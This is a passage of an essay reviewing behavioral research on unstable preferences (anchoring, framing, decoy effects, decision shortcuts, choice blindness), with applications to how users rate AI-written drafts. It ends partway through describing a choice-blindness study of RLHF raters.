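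In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a 2013 post on their blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied that the Bologna study was not a failed replication. Its estimate was so imprecise that it was consistent with both no effect and a larger percentage effect than the original. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them, and rounding to 5 cents would have hidden small differences. Simonsohn and colleagues also found that four of the five original experiments had p-values below 0.01 and the fifth had one below 0.02, whereas selective reporting tends to produce p-values just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

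I think the reply is right about what the rerun could show. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing conclusions from one small experiment, and the original data for the noise experiment are lost, which makes a proper comparison difficult. But the rerun gives some reason to doubt the size of the original effect. The original effect was about 0.94 standard deviations, and the Bologna estimate was 0.26, with a confidence interval that had an upper limit of about 0.7.

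### Does the number have to look informative?

Imprecision can't explain the result in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020). The researchers gave 316 people in Amsterdam a bottle of wine to sell. Each person rolled a ten-sided die twice, normally with an experimenter watching, to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, and said whether they would sell the wine for that much. Then they named the lowest price they would accept. People with above-median rolls asked for €6.07 on average, and those with lower rolls asked for €5.79. Each extra euro in the rolled price was associated with an increase of about 2 cents in the asking price, which is indistinguishable from zero.

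Ioannidis and colleagues then pooled earlier experiments that had used real incentives. They found a sizable effect where the anchor was informative or might have seemed so, and none where people could clearly see it was random. They put social security numbers in the first category, because about a third of the participants in a 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson thought their number was informative. On this account, people know roughly how much they like wine but can be too ready to treat a number as information about its price, so anchoring does not show that they lack a preference.

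There is also good evidence that an arbitrary number does affect what people will pay. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, had some students use their social security digits and others draw a card from a deck of 100. The cards affected prices as much as the digits did. They found the effect again when they varied the cover story, and again when each product had its own random number and some students first recalled what they had paid for similar things. Across their first two experiments and three earlier studies, raising the number by $1 raised the buying price by about 23 cents, so considering $70 instead of $20 would add about $11.

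Ioannidis and colleagues classed the card experiments as questionable because the instructions did not rule out a link between the number and the true price. That seems a little strained for a card from a shuffled deck. Their category of plainly random anchors also contained only their own experiment and those of Fudenberg and colleagues, which is little evidence for concluding that such anchors never work, so the question remains open.

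Yoon and colleagues did find that the effect was stronger when more of the numbers were prices people would seriously consider. In their first experiment, 91% of the students valued the chocolates at $25 or less, so most numbers between $0 and $99 were absurd prices to them, and the correlation was only 0.12. For the keyboard, where the numbers covered far more of the plausible range, it was 0.26. The price-range model predicts this difference, since a buyer can respond automatically to a number outside their range and has nothing left to settle. The difference in range may explain part of the weak effect at UCLA, but not the null result in Amsterdam, where the die produced prices both above and below what most people wanted for the wine.

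### The average across studies

*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices from 24 articles. The pooled correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.34). Squaring that correlation shows that the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's prices. In the original classroom experiment, the figure was between 10% and 27%, depending on the product.

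The effect varied between studies, and Li and colleagues estimated that 88% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The correlation was 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the product, such as a price another buyer had paid, and 0.21 for explicitly random ones. The second figure is still clearly above zero, but it includes studies that used social security numbers, which Ioannidis and colleagues would not accept as plainly random. Effects were smaller when the anchor was in different units from the price and, in most versions of the analysis, when people were selling rather than buying. Using real money made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for other features of the studies.

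*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much wider synthesis, covers 2,601 effects from all kinds of numerical judgment, most of which need not involve preferences. People's answers after high and low anchors differed by 0.83 standard deviations on average, which is large. But the effects were smaller or absent when the anchors were random numbers or when people had incentives. The two syntheses disagree about incentives, and for prices I would give more weight to the one that covers only prices.

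Merely seeing a number probably has very little effect on what people will pay. Dogerlioglu-Demir and Koçaş reported that incidental numbers, such as the one in a restaurant's name, affect how much people will pay. According to *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Shanks and colleagues found no such effect in 2020, but found robust anchoring when people had to think about the number. Brzozowicz (*The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks*, 2020) ran four laboratory experiments with a cosmetic product and found that only the real price of a similar product changed what people would pay.

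### Prices are less secure than rankings

An arbitrary number can shift what people say a thing is worth, but on average by much less than the keyboard figures suggest. The other half of the original finding has had less attention. When Ariely and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with longer sounds, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 and those with low ones for $3.55. But when everyone then ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the number had no detectable effect on where they put it.

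An arbitrary number can shift the absolute amount people state, whether in dollars or in seconds. In another experiment, people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the sound. Those who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. Both groups would still endure more sound to avoid a bigger drink.

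Rankings can also be unstable. A keyboard and a trackball are easy to rank, as are a better and a worse wine. Chocolates and wine are harder to compare, and the students with the lowest numbers offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the average wine, while those with the highest offered a good deal more for the wine. With 11 students in each fifth, this could be chance, but 95% agreement on an obvious comparison is little evidence of agreement on a difficult one. The reversals between choosing and pricing show that a ranking can depend on the method used to obtain it.

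A user's score out of ten for an assistant's work is more like a price than a ranking. Suppose two users read the same two wedding speeches and both prefer the second. One gives the first speech a 5 and therefore the second a 6, while the other starts at 8 and goes up to 9. If the starting score was partly arbitrary, or the assistant's first draft set the standard, a tester can learn little about the users' tastes from the three-point gap between them, and more from the order in which they ranked the speeches.

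## How much do wording and the other options on offer move a choice?

A change of wording can move a choice without any anchor. The best-known example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. An unusual disease is about to reach the United States, and 600 people will die if nobody acts. One group of students chose between these programs:

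- Program A will save 200 people.
- Program B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 people and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

Another group chose between these:

- Under Program C, 400 people will die.
- Under Program D, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 people will die.

Programs A and C are the same, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose A, while only 22% of the second group chose C. This difference violates description invariance. Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen a different program had they read the other version.

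Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each additional life or dollar matters less to them than the one before. The wording sets the starting point. "Saved" prompts people to start from 600 deaths and count the survivors, while "die" prompts them to start from no deaths and count the victims.

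Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a gain or loss grows with its square root. Saving 200 people is worth √200, or about 14.1, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2, so the certain program looks better. In the other version, 400 certain deaths count as −√400, or −20, while a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths counts as −2/3 × √600, or about −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and weights losses more heavily than gains, but the preference reverses even without these adjustments. Researchers later repeated the 1979 experiments behind prospect theory in many countries. According to Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, they replicated 90% of the results that test the theory most directly, though some effects were weaker.

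Wording also affects medical choices. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. One version of the question said that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 are alive after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Another version gave the same statistics as deaths, with 10 people dying during or soon after surgery and none dying during radiation.

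Tversky and Kahneman report in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. Cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems to impress people more than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

### Repeating the framing experiments

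The disease problem has replicated much better than most findings in this field. FORRT's entry on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* lists four replications of the 1981 article, all successful. In one of them, the Many Labs project of 2014, 36 research teams gave people the disease problem and found an effect of *d* = 0.60, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the two versions. If choices split about evenly overall, that is a gap of roughly 29 percentage points. The effect is still substantial, though about half the original, which was about 1.16 on the same scale.

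The second Many Labs project, in 2018, tested a different problem from the same article on 7,228 people. They imagined buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and could save a fixed sum on one of them by going to another branch of the shop. When the saving was on the cheap item, 49% would make the trip, compared with 32% when the same saving was on the expensive item (*d* = 0.40).

The clearest failure comes from Gaines's (2025) *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*. In the fall of 2020, he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine being in charge of their state's COVID policy. In the scenario, ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and two slower ways of reopening had the same possible outcomes as the original programs. The certain option was only about 5 percentage points more popular when the outcomes were described as lives saved rather than as deaths,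 and that difference could be due to chance.

Gaines's own data give little support to one explanation of his result, that people choose more carefully when a problem is real and familiar. Among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points, though the group was too small for this to be statistically significant. He also mentions that he accidentally changed the wording to promise to save "200 of those 600 people", which made it easier to see that the two options had the same average outcome. Most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that he compared with his own were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, although none matched the original. Otterbring and colleagues, whose 2021 replication FORRT also lists, found the effect with both real and invented diseases. Gaines's result therefore looks like an exception, probably partly because of his wording.

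### Decoys and compromises

A choice can also change when the wording stays the same and someone adds an option. Take the two cameras from the first section and give them prices and scores for picture quality:

| Camera | Price | Picture quality (out of 10) | When it is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $200 | 6 | Always |
| Better | $350 | 8 | Always |
| Decoy | $350 | 7 | Added to test the attraction effect |
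| Deluxe | $550 | 9 | Added to test the compromise effect |

The Better camera *dominates* the decoy, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The Basic camera doesn't, because it is cheaper but takes worse pictures. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first reported the attraction effect in 1982, using decoys of this kind. Nothing on the menu dominates the Deluxe camera, but adding it makes the Better camera the middle option, and an option gains appeal from being in the middle. Itamar Simonson reported this compromise effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989).

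Both effects break menu independence. Write P(*x* | *S*) for the share of people who choose *x* from menu *S*. In terms of shares, menu independence requires the ratio of two options to stay the same when the menu grows from *S* to *T*:

P(*x* | *S*) / P(*y* | *S*) = P(*x* | *T*) / P(*y* | *T*)

A weaker principle, called *regularity*, requires only that a new option never increases an old option's share, so P(*x* | *T*) ≤ P(*x* | *S*). Suppose half of shoppers choose the Better camera from the original pair. If 60% choose it after the decoy is added, that violates both principles. If the Deluxe camera is added instead and takes 25% of sales, leaving 45% for Better and 30% for Basic, that violates menu independence but not regularity. In 1977 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described regularity as the one principle of rational choice that no data had contradicted, but the attraction effect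 has since been shown to violate it.

Simonson and Tversky proposed in 1992 that people compare rates of exchange. Going from Basic to Better costs $75 per point of picture quality. Going from Basic to the decoy adds one point for $150, and going from Better to Deluxe adds one point for $200, so $75 looks like a bargain by comparison. A decoy also gives people an easy reason for their choice, since anyone can defend buying a camera that takes better pictures than another at the same price.

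### Decoys among real products

For three decades, researchers treated the attraction effect as one of the best-established findings in consumer research. They reported it in honeybees, cats and slime molds. In *Predictably Irrational*, Dan Ariely described a class of business students in which adding a decoy raised the share choosing one option from 32% to 84%.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that nearly all the human experiments gave people tables of numbers, whereas shoppers usually look at a television or taste a drink. They ran 19 studies, with 68 to 681 people in each, in which people could see or taste at least one attribute of the product, or learned about it without numbers. None of the studies produced an attraction effect, and the decoy reduced the share of the similar option about as often as it increased it. In one study, people tasted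 cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a half-strength grape drink. The share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39% when the half-strength drink was on offer. Frederick and colleagues call this kind of fall a *repulsion effect*.

These products differ from the usual ones in many ways, so the researchers also kept the options the same and changed only how they presented them. In one experiment, 507 people could choose a 73% chance of $197 or a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which has both worse odds and a smaller payoff than the second bet. When people read the odds as numbers, the decoy raised the second bet's share from 14% to 28%. When they saw the odds as a shaded part of a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26%. In a similar experiment with 791 people, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

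The result was similar for televisions. A decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when people read a numerical quality score, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when they looked at a sample picture. The fall was only marginally significant, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the study online with 4,033 people. The increase with numerical scores replicated.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product and got a reliable result only 11 times. That is more than the four or five expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but very few for such a well-known finding.

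Huber, Payne and Puto replied that many of these studies had not met the conditions the effect needs. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) lists the problems they identified. People may already strongly prefer one of the original options, fail to notice that one option dominates the decoy, differ in which attributes they care about, or have strong feelings about the decoy itself. The Kool-Aid study could easily have had some of these problems, because someone who likes cherry has no reason to switch to grape, and a watery grape drink might put people off grape altogether. But Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, avoided all of these problems when they asked people to choose between films, and they found an effect of almost exactly zero.

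Decoys can shift choices even when the options are not described in numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed about 1,500 people pictures of olive oil bottles. A bigger bottle cost more, and each decoy was the same size as one of the full bottles but contained less oil. With only the two full bottles on offer, 42.5% chose the big one. Adding a partly filled big bottle raised the full big bottle's share to 69.9%, while adding a partly filled small bottle raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%.

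Brendl and colleagues argue that a decoy's effect depends on whether people can see an attribute as an amount. A person can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but not that green is twice red. In their experiments on attributes such as color, with 6,005 participants in total, the decoys produced repulsion instead. This fits the Kool-Aid and film results, since flavor and plot are not amounts. It fits the wheel results less well, because people can see the shaded part of a wheel as an amount.

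How people compare the options may matter too. In the eye-tracking study *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice* (Spektor, Kellen and Klauer, 2022), 55 people made hundreds of choices between bets whose payoffs appeared as partly filled bars. On average, adding a decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled. Participants mostly compared whole options, and this effect was weaker the more they compared one attribute at a time.

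*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* suggests that many of the failures could have occurred because the decoy was worse than both other options, not just the target. Suppose people must choose the largest of three rectangles: a target 10 units wide and 5 high, a competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and a decoy 10 wide and 4 high. If width and height are compared separately, only the target dominates the decoy, because the decoy is wider than the competitor. But people are judging area, and the decoy's area is 40 while the other two each have an area of 50. In pairwise comparisons, the target and the competitor tie and each beats the decoy, so the decoy gives neither an advantage. If the competitor could not beat the decoy, the target would have one more win than the competitor.

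In four experiments, the researchers tested this idea with rectangles and star shapes. They designed the stars so that people would easily see that the target beat the decoy but would find the competitor harder to compare with it. The stars produced an attraction effect in a triangular layout where earlier studies had found repulsion. Rectangles in that layout produced no overall effect.

The argument is plausible, but the experiments used shapes with a correct answer, so it may not extend to films or drinks. If it does, the effect would still exist but apply to fewer choices. Most people would presumably prefer full-strength cherry to watery grape, just as they would prefer full-strength grape. Poor products in shops are often worse than both of the good ones, and on this account they should not shift anyone's choice.

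Sales data suggest that the effect exists outside the laboratory but is small. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analyzed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They picked pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings, and checked whether either was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale. When one was, its share rose by roughly 1%, and the size of the effect depended on shoppers' purchase histories. The researchers had to infer what was on the shelf from what people bought that day, and an average of several wines only approximates a decoy. Still, the 1% rise is much smaller than the jump that Ariely reported.

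### Context as information

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that responding to wording or to an extra option is not always a mistake. The principles that such responses violate assume that the context gives people no relevant information. But in ordinary life it often does, because people don't choose their words, set defaults or stock shelves at random.

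Framing effects have been compared to a visual illusion in which two identical tabletops seem to have different shapes. The brain reads the drawing as a scene with depth, and real tables that produced such an image would have different shapes. A man who lost his sight at age 3 and regained it forty years later sees the two tabletops as equal, but only because his impaired vision makes depth hard to see.

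Experiments show that speakers convey information through their choice of wording. When a 4-ounce container holds 2 ounces of liquid, people are more likely to call it "half empty" if it started full than if it started empty. They are also more likely to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if it saves more patients than the old one. A patient who hears that 90% of people survive a treatment can therefore reasonably infer that it is better than the alternatives, while one who hears that 10% die has less reason to think so.

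McKenzie and colleagues propose a different test of rationality, which they call *dynamic coherence*. Description invariance, procedure invariance and menu independence are static, since they require a ranking to stay the same when the context changes. Dynamic coherence allows the ranking to change if the context changes what the person believes about the options, but the change must match the effect those beliefs would have on anyone's preferences. For example, a user who receives three wedding speeches that all last five minutes may conclude that five minutes is normal, and so find a two-minute draft less appealing. The user has not contradicted themselves, because their preference changed in response to something they learned.

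Sher and McKenzie tested this in 2014 with the two applicants for a programming job, whom people rank differently side by side than alone. Participants saw one or both applicants and estimated how many programs a weak, an average and a strong candidate would have written. Their estimates varied with the applicants they had seen. The researchers then gave these estimates to new participants, who each saw only one applicant, and the reversal appeared again. None of the new participants had seen the applicants side by side, so the beliefs alone were enough to produce it. Leong and colleagues found in 2017 that listeners' inferences are also enough to produce framing effects like the one with survival rates, and that blocking the inferences weakens the effects.

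The same account applies to defaults, the options people get by doing nothing. Countries that treat everyone as an organ donor unless they object have much higher effective consent rates than countries that ask people to sign up. Employees are much more likely to participate in a retirement plan if their employer enrolls them automatically. These differences violate procedure invariance, because asking people to opt in and asking them to opt out are two ways of asking the same question. Some people keep the default to avoid effort, but default effects occur even when switching takes the same effort in both directions.

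McKenzie and colleagues argue that people also read a default as a recommendation. In a 2006 experiment, participants who learned that policymakers had made organ donation the default were more likely to infer that the policymakers approved of it. This inference was sound, because when other participants imagined setting the policy themselves, those who were willing to donate, or thought that people ought to, were much more likely to make donation the default. A third of the undergraduates in that research weren't sure whether they were willing to be donors, so they had good reason to consider a recommendation.

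Menus can be informative in the same way. A shopper who has average tastes and knows it, but knows little about cameras, might sensibly pick the middle option on display. In 1997 Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer measured how much of the effect of menus on choice such reasoning could explain. Participants first described their tastes relative to other people's, then saw two or three products and estimated how good each one was compared with the whole market. From these answers the researchers predicted how much adding a third product would change each choice. Participants made their choices a week later. The attraction and compromise effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but inference from the menu accounted for most of them.

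Sensible inferences can even lead a person's choices in a circle. Müller-Trede and colleagues (2015) invented three attributes for sound systems, so that nobody could know what a good value was:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who sees only two systems at a time can do little better than pick the one that wins on more attributes. This rule leads them to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. When participants chose repeatedly, a third of them showed statistically clear cycles like this. They had judged each pair sensibly on the evidence they had, but an economist would see them as money pumps.

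### What information does not explain

McKenzie and colleagues do not claim that all preference construction is rational, and a rational account does not explain all of their own evidence. Blocking people's inferences weakened framing effects but did not remove them, and the menu effects were larger than the rational model predicted.

The effect of other options is harder to explain as learning when people choose between bets with stated odds. Someone choosing between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516 already has all the facts about both, so they can learn little from seeing a worse bet. Adding one as a decoy doubled the second bet's share when people read the odds as numbers, but had almost no effect when they saw the same bets' odds on a wheel. That looks more like a by-product of comparing numbers than like learning. Openly random anchors raise a similar problem because they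 carry no information, so learning from them can't explain any effect they have on a price.

The information account also does not easily explain the lung cancer study. A doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that a treatment is good, but participants read about both treatments in the same terms, so the hint should have favored surgery and radiation equally. Participants might still infer from talk of deaths that the speaker worries most about patients dying on the operating table, but that is a different inference from the one in the experiments.

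David Mandel has argued that the two versions of the disease problem differ in meaning. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, which would make the certain program better in the first version than in the second. According to Data Colada, Mandel found that 58% of people chose the certain program in the original saving version and 26% in the original death version. When he added the word "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. That halved the gap from 32 points to 16, but each version had only about 38 participants, so the reduction could easily be chance.

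Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article contains a better example of a plain mistake. They asked 150 people to make two decisions and to look at both before answering:

- The first decision was between (A) a sure gain of $240 and (B) a 25% chance to gain $1,000.
- The second was between (C) a sure loss of $750 and (D) a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

The most popular combination was A and D, which 73% of people picked, while only 3% picked B and C. Adding up the amounts shows what they had chosen:

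- A and D together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760.
- B and C together give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750.

B and C are $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the combined bets, all of them chose B and C. A version with real money gave a pattern similar to the first. No hint in the wording could make it reasonable to give up $10 in every case. The participants had all the facts they needed and only had to add two numbers together.

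## How is a preference built, and do people notice?

Most of the people who gave up $10 in that last problem probably answered each question on its own because that was easier than adding the bets together. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) built a theory of choice around saving effort in this way. They hold that people know several ways of choosing and pick one by weighing the effort it takes against its likely accuracy.

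### Shortcuts that suit the task

The thorough way to choose is to score each option on every attribute, multiply each score by the attribute's importance, and add up the results. A *lexicographic* shortcut is to take whichever option is best on the most important attribute. Another shortcut is to ignore importance and add up the plain scores. Suppose our user has three drafts of the wedding speech, and firm views about how good each one is and how much each quality matters:

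| | Warmth (importance 0.5) | Humor (0.3) | Brevity (0.2) | Weighted total | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 14 |
| Draft B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 19 |
| Draft C | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 20 |

Draft B wins under the thorough method, draft A under the lexicographic shortcut, and draft C when the plain scores are added. The user's values are the same in all three cases, so the winner changes only because of how those values are combined.

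*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) simulated ten such methods on a computer and counted the small steps each one took, such as reading a number or comparing two. Some shortcuts were nearly as accurate as the thorough method with much less effort, though none did well in every situation. Under a tight deadline, several were more accurate than the thorough method, because someone using it can run out of time before reaching the last option.

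The researchers then watched 16 Duke University students choose between gambles. Each of the 40 problems offered four gambles with four possible payoffs of up to $9.99, and each student played one of their choices for real money at the end. As in Schkade and Johnson's experiment on reversals, students had to uncover each figure, here by opening one of 20 boxes on the screen. With no time limit, they opened boxes an average of 35 times per problem, so they must have reopened some. With a 15-second limit, they opened boxes only 16.7 times, too few to see every figure, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67.

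A deadline forces people to look at less information even if they have no sensible plan, so those numbers alone are weak evidence that people adapt. The researchers therefore also varied the odds. When the four outcomes are about equally likely, ignoring the odds and adding up the payoffs works well. When one outcome is far more likely than the rest, comparing the gambles on that outcome alone works better. Each shortcut takes the same effort in both cases, so people who switch are presumably trying to be more accurate. Payne and colleagues report that people were highly adaptive to such differences.

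People don't always adapt well. In the experiments in *When time is money*, thinking for longer had a cost, and participants had a lower expected payoff when they aimed to be accurate than when they aimed to save effort.

On this account, a preference is unstable when the options have different strengths, so that different shortcuts lead to different choices, and something about the task makes a person switch shortcuts. The user might pick draft A in the taxi to the reception but draft B with an hour to spare. If one draft were the warmest, the funniest and the shortest, every shortcut would lead the user to it and the deadline wouldn't matter.

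### Questions put to memory

People often have to recall what they like about an option, since they rarely have a table of scores in front of them. In 2007 Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed *query theory* to describe this process. A person silently asks a series of questions, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why would I rather have the money?", and answers them one at a time. The task influences which question comes first. People recall more reasons for the first question than for later ones, partly because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the opposite set.

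Johnson, Häubl and Keinan used the theory to explain the *endowment effect*, the finding that people ask for more to part with something they own than others would give up to get it. Some participants received a mug they could sell, while others could choose between a mug and cash. They listed their thoughts as they decided what the mug was worth. The researchers scored the order of each list from 1, if every thought in the mug's favor came before every thought against it, to −1 for the reverse. Sellers averaged 0.62 and the others 0.26.

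People might list favorable thoughts first because they have already settled on a high price, so the researchers also set the order themselves. When sellers had to begin with the reasons against keeping the mug, the endowment effect shrank or disappeared. This is good evidence that the order affects the price, though the instruction may also have led sellers to think the drawbacks were important.

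Query theory predicts that preferences will be unstable when a person can remember good reasons on both sides and the question determines which side they recall first. If a tester first asks what the speech should celebrate, our user will think of the camping trip. If the tester first asks what it should avoid, the user will think of the year the sisters did not speak, and may end up wanting a shorter and safer speech. But someone with a nut allergy will want a cake without nuts whichever question comes first.

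### Weights that follow the choice

In the table of drafts, warmth has an importance of 0.5 before the user chooses anything. According to *constraint satisfaction* models, the process of choosing can also change how important each quality is. As a person begins to lean towards an option, its strengths seem more important and its weaknesses less so. This makes the person lean further, until one option is clearly ahead.

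In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak had 80 students rate features of jobs, such as a private office or a long commute, before they heard about any offers. The students then chose between offers from two invented companies. Splendor offered a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $39,400 and gave little vacation. Bonnie's Best paid $40,800 and gave more vacation, but came with a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. Half the students were told that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial one, and the other half were told the reverse. When Splendor was in the fun part of town, 92% chose it, and when Bonnie's Best was there, 72% chose Bonnie's Best.

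When the students rated the other features again, their ratings had shifted to favor the job they chose. Those who chose Splendor now rated its advantages higher and its rival's advantages lower. Good restaurants near the office are a reason to take a job, but they don't affect how bad a cubicle is.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the difference in location and told students to hold off deciding because one of the companies might be bought out. Students who later chose Bonnie's Best had already shifted their ratings, which suggests that the shift helps people decide and is not just a way of defending the decision afterwards. Among those who chose Splendor, the early shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

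The shifts don't seem to last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2007), 28 students rated the features before choosing, straight after, and a week later. After a week, their ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to about where they started. In another experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings returned in only 10 to 15 minutes for three of the four groups of choosers.

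The importance ratings, on a scale from 0 to 8, did not return as closely to their starting levels. Aspects that favored the chosen job and aspects that counted against it both started at 5.7. After the choice they were at 5.9 and 4.6, and a week later at 5.2 and 4.8. The gap had mostly closed, but both ratings were lower than at the start.

Constraint satisfaction therefore predicts that a preference will be least stable around the moment of choosing, especially when the choice is close. The shift exaggerates the preference but usually doesn't reverse it, since the students' choices generally fitted their first ratings. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to a person or the person keeps going back over the decision. They also note that their students had nothing real at stake. Still, a tester who asks our user how much warmth matters just after the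 user has picked the tender draft may get an inflated answer, so it would be better to wait a quarter of an hour.

All three processes could shape the same decision, and scale compatibility could add to them by drawing attention to money when the question asks for a price. All of this can happen without the person noticing. A student who had just chosen Splendor could probably have explained what is wrong with cubicles without realizing that cubicles had bothered them less that morning.

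### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and sometimes asked for the reasons for the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the other face. The participant then picked up the photograph they had rejected and had to explain why they had chosen it.

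Participants caught 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they identified afterwards. Participants with unlimited time did somewhat better, but they caught no more than 27% at the time, even when the two faces looked quite different.

Some of the reasons people gave could only have been about the face in their hand, as when someone who had chosen a blond woman said they liked the dark hair of the woman they were now looking at. Others could only have been about the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the new photo looked solemn. Some were too general to match to either face. Raters who did not know which photos had been swapped found explanations given after a swap just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Of the participants who noticed no swaps, 84% believed they would have noticed one.

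Johansson and colleagues called this failure *choice blindness*. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated it in various domains. Some have found that people like the swapped-in option more in the seconds after the choice, which resembles the shift in the job ratings.

### Do people fail to notice, or just not say?

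Detection rates vary a lot between experiments. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants caught 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad faces, including those they identified afterwards. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered people's ratings instead of their choices, and participants detected 40.5% of 264 alterations. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* caught about 10% immediately but more than half afterwards, while children choosing toys caught half or more immediately.

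The adolescents' results suggest that people may notice more than they say. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, and identified 92% either then or afterwards. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on swaps they didn't object to. Of the ten participants who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.

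Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is mainly a reluctance to speak up. That is convincing for their participants, since 30 of the 41 mentioned the swaps before anyone told them about the manipulation. It fits the original study less well. When Johansson and colleagues began their interviews by asking whether anything had seemed odd, the answers revealed only one more swap that someone had noticed. Grassi's participants also had more opportunity to become suspicious, with eight swaps on a computer rather than three by sleight of hand, and only 10 of the 41 objected to the first. Some people in these experiments probably miss the swap while others see it and play along, in proportions that depend on the design.

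This dispute matters less than it seems for judging what an explanation is worth. Someone who knows they have the wrong picture and explains it anyway has still given a plausible account of a choice they did not make.

### Swapped AI replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on the kind of task developers use to collect RLHF ratings. Fifty crowdworkers each picked the better reply in 20 pairs of AI replies. On half of the trials, they then saw one reply under a heading that said they had selected it, and had to justify the choice. On four of these trials per worker, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

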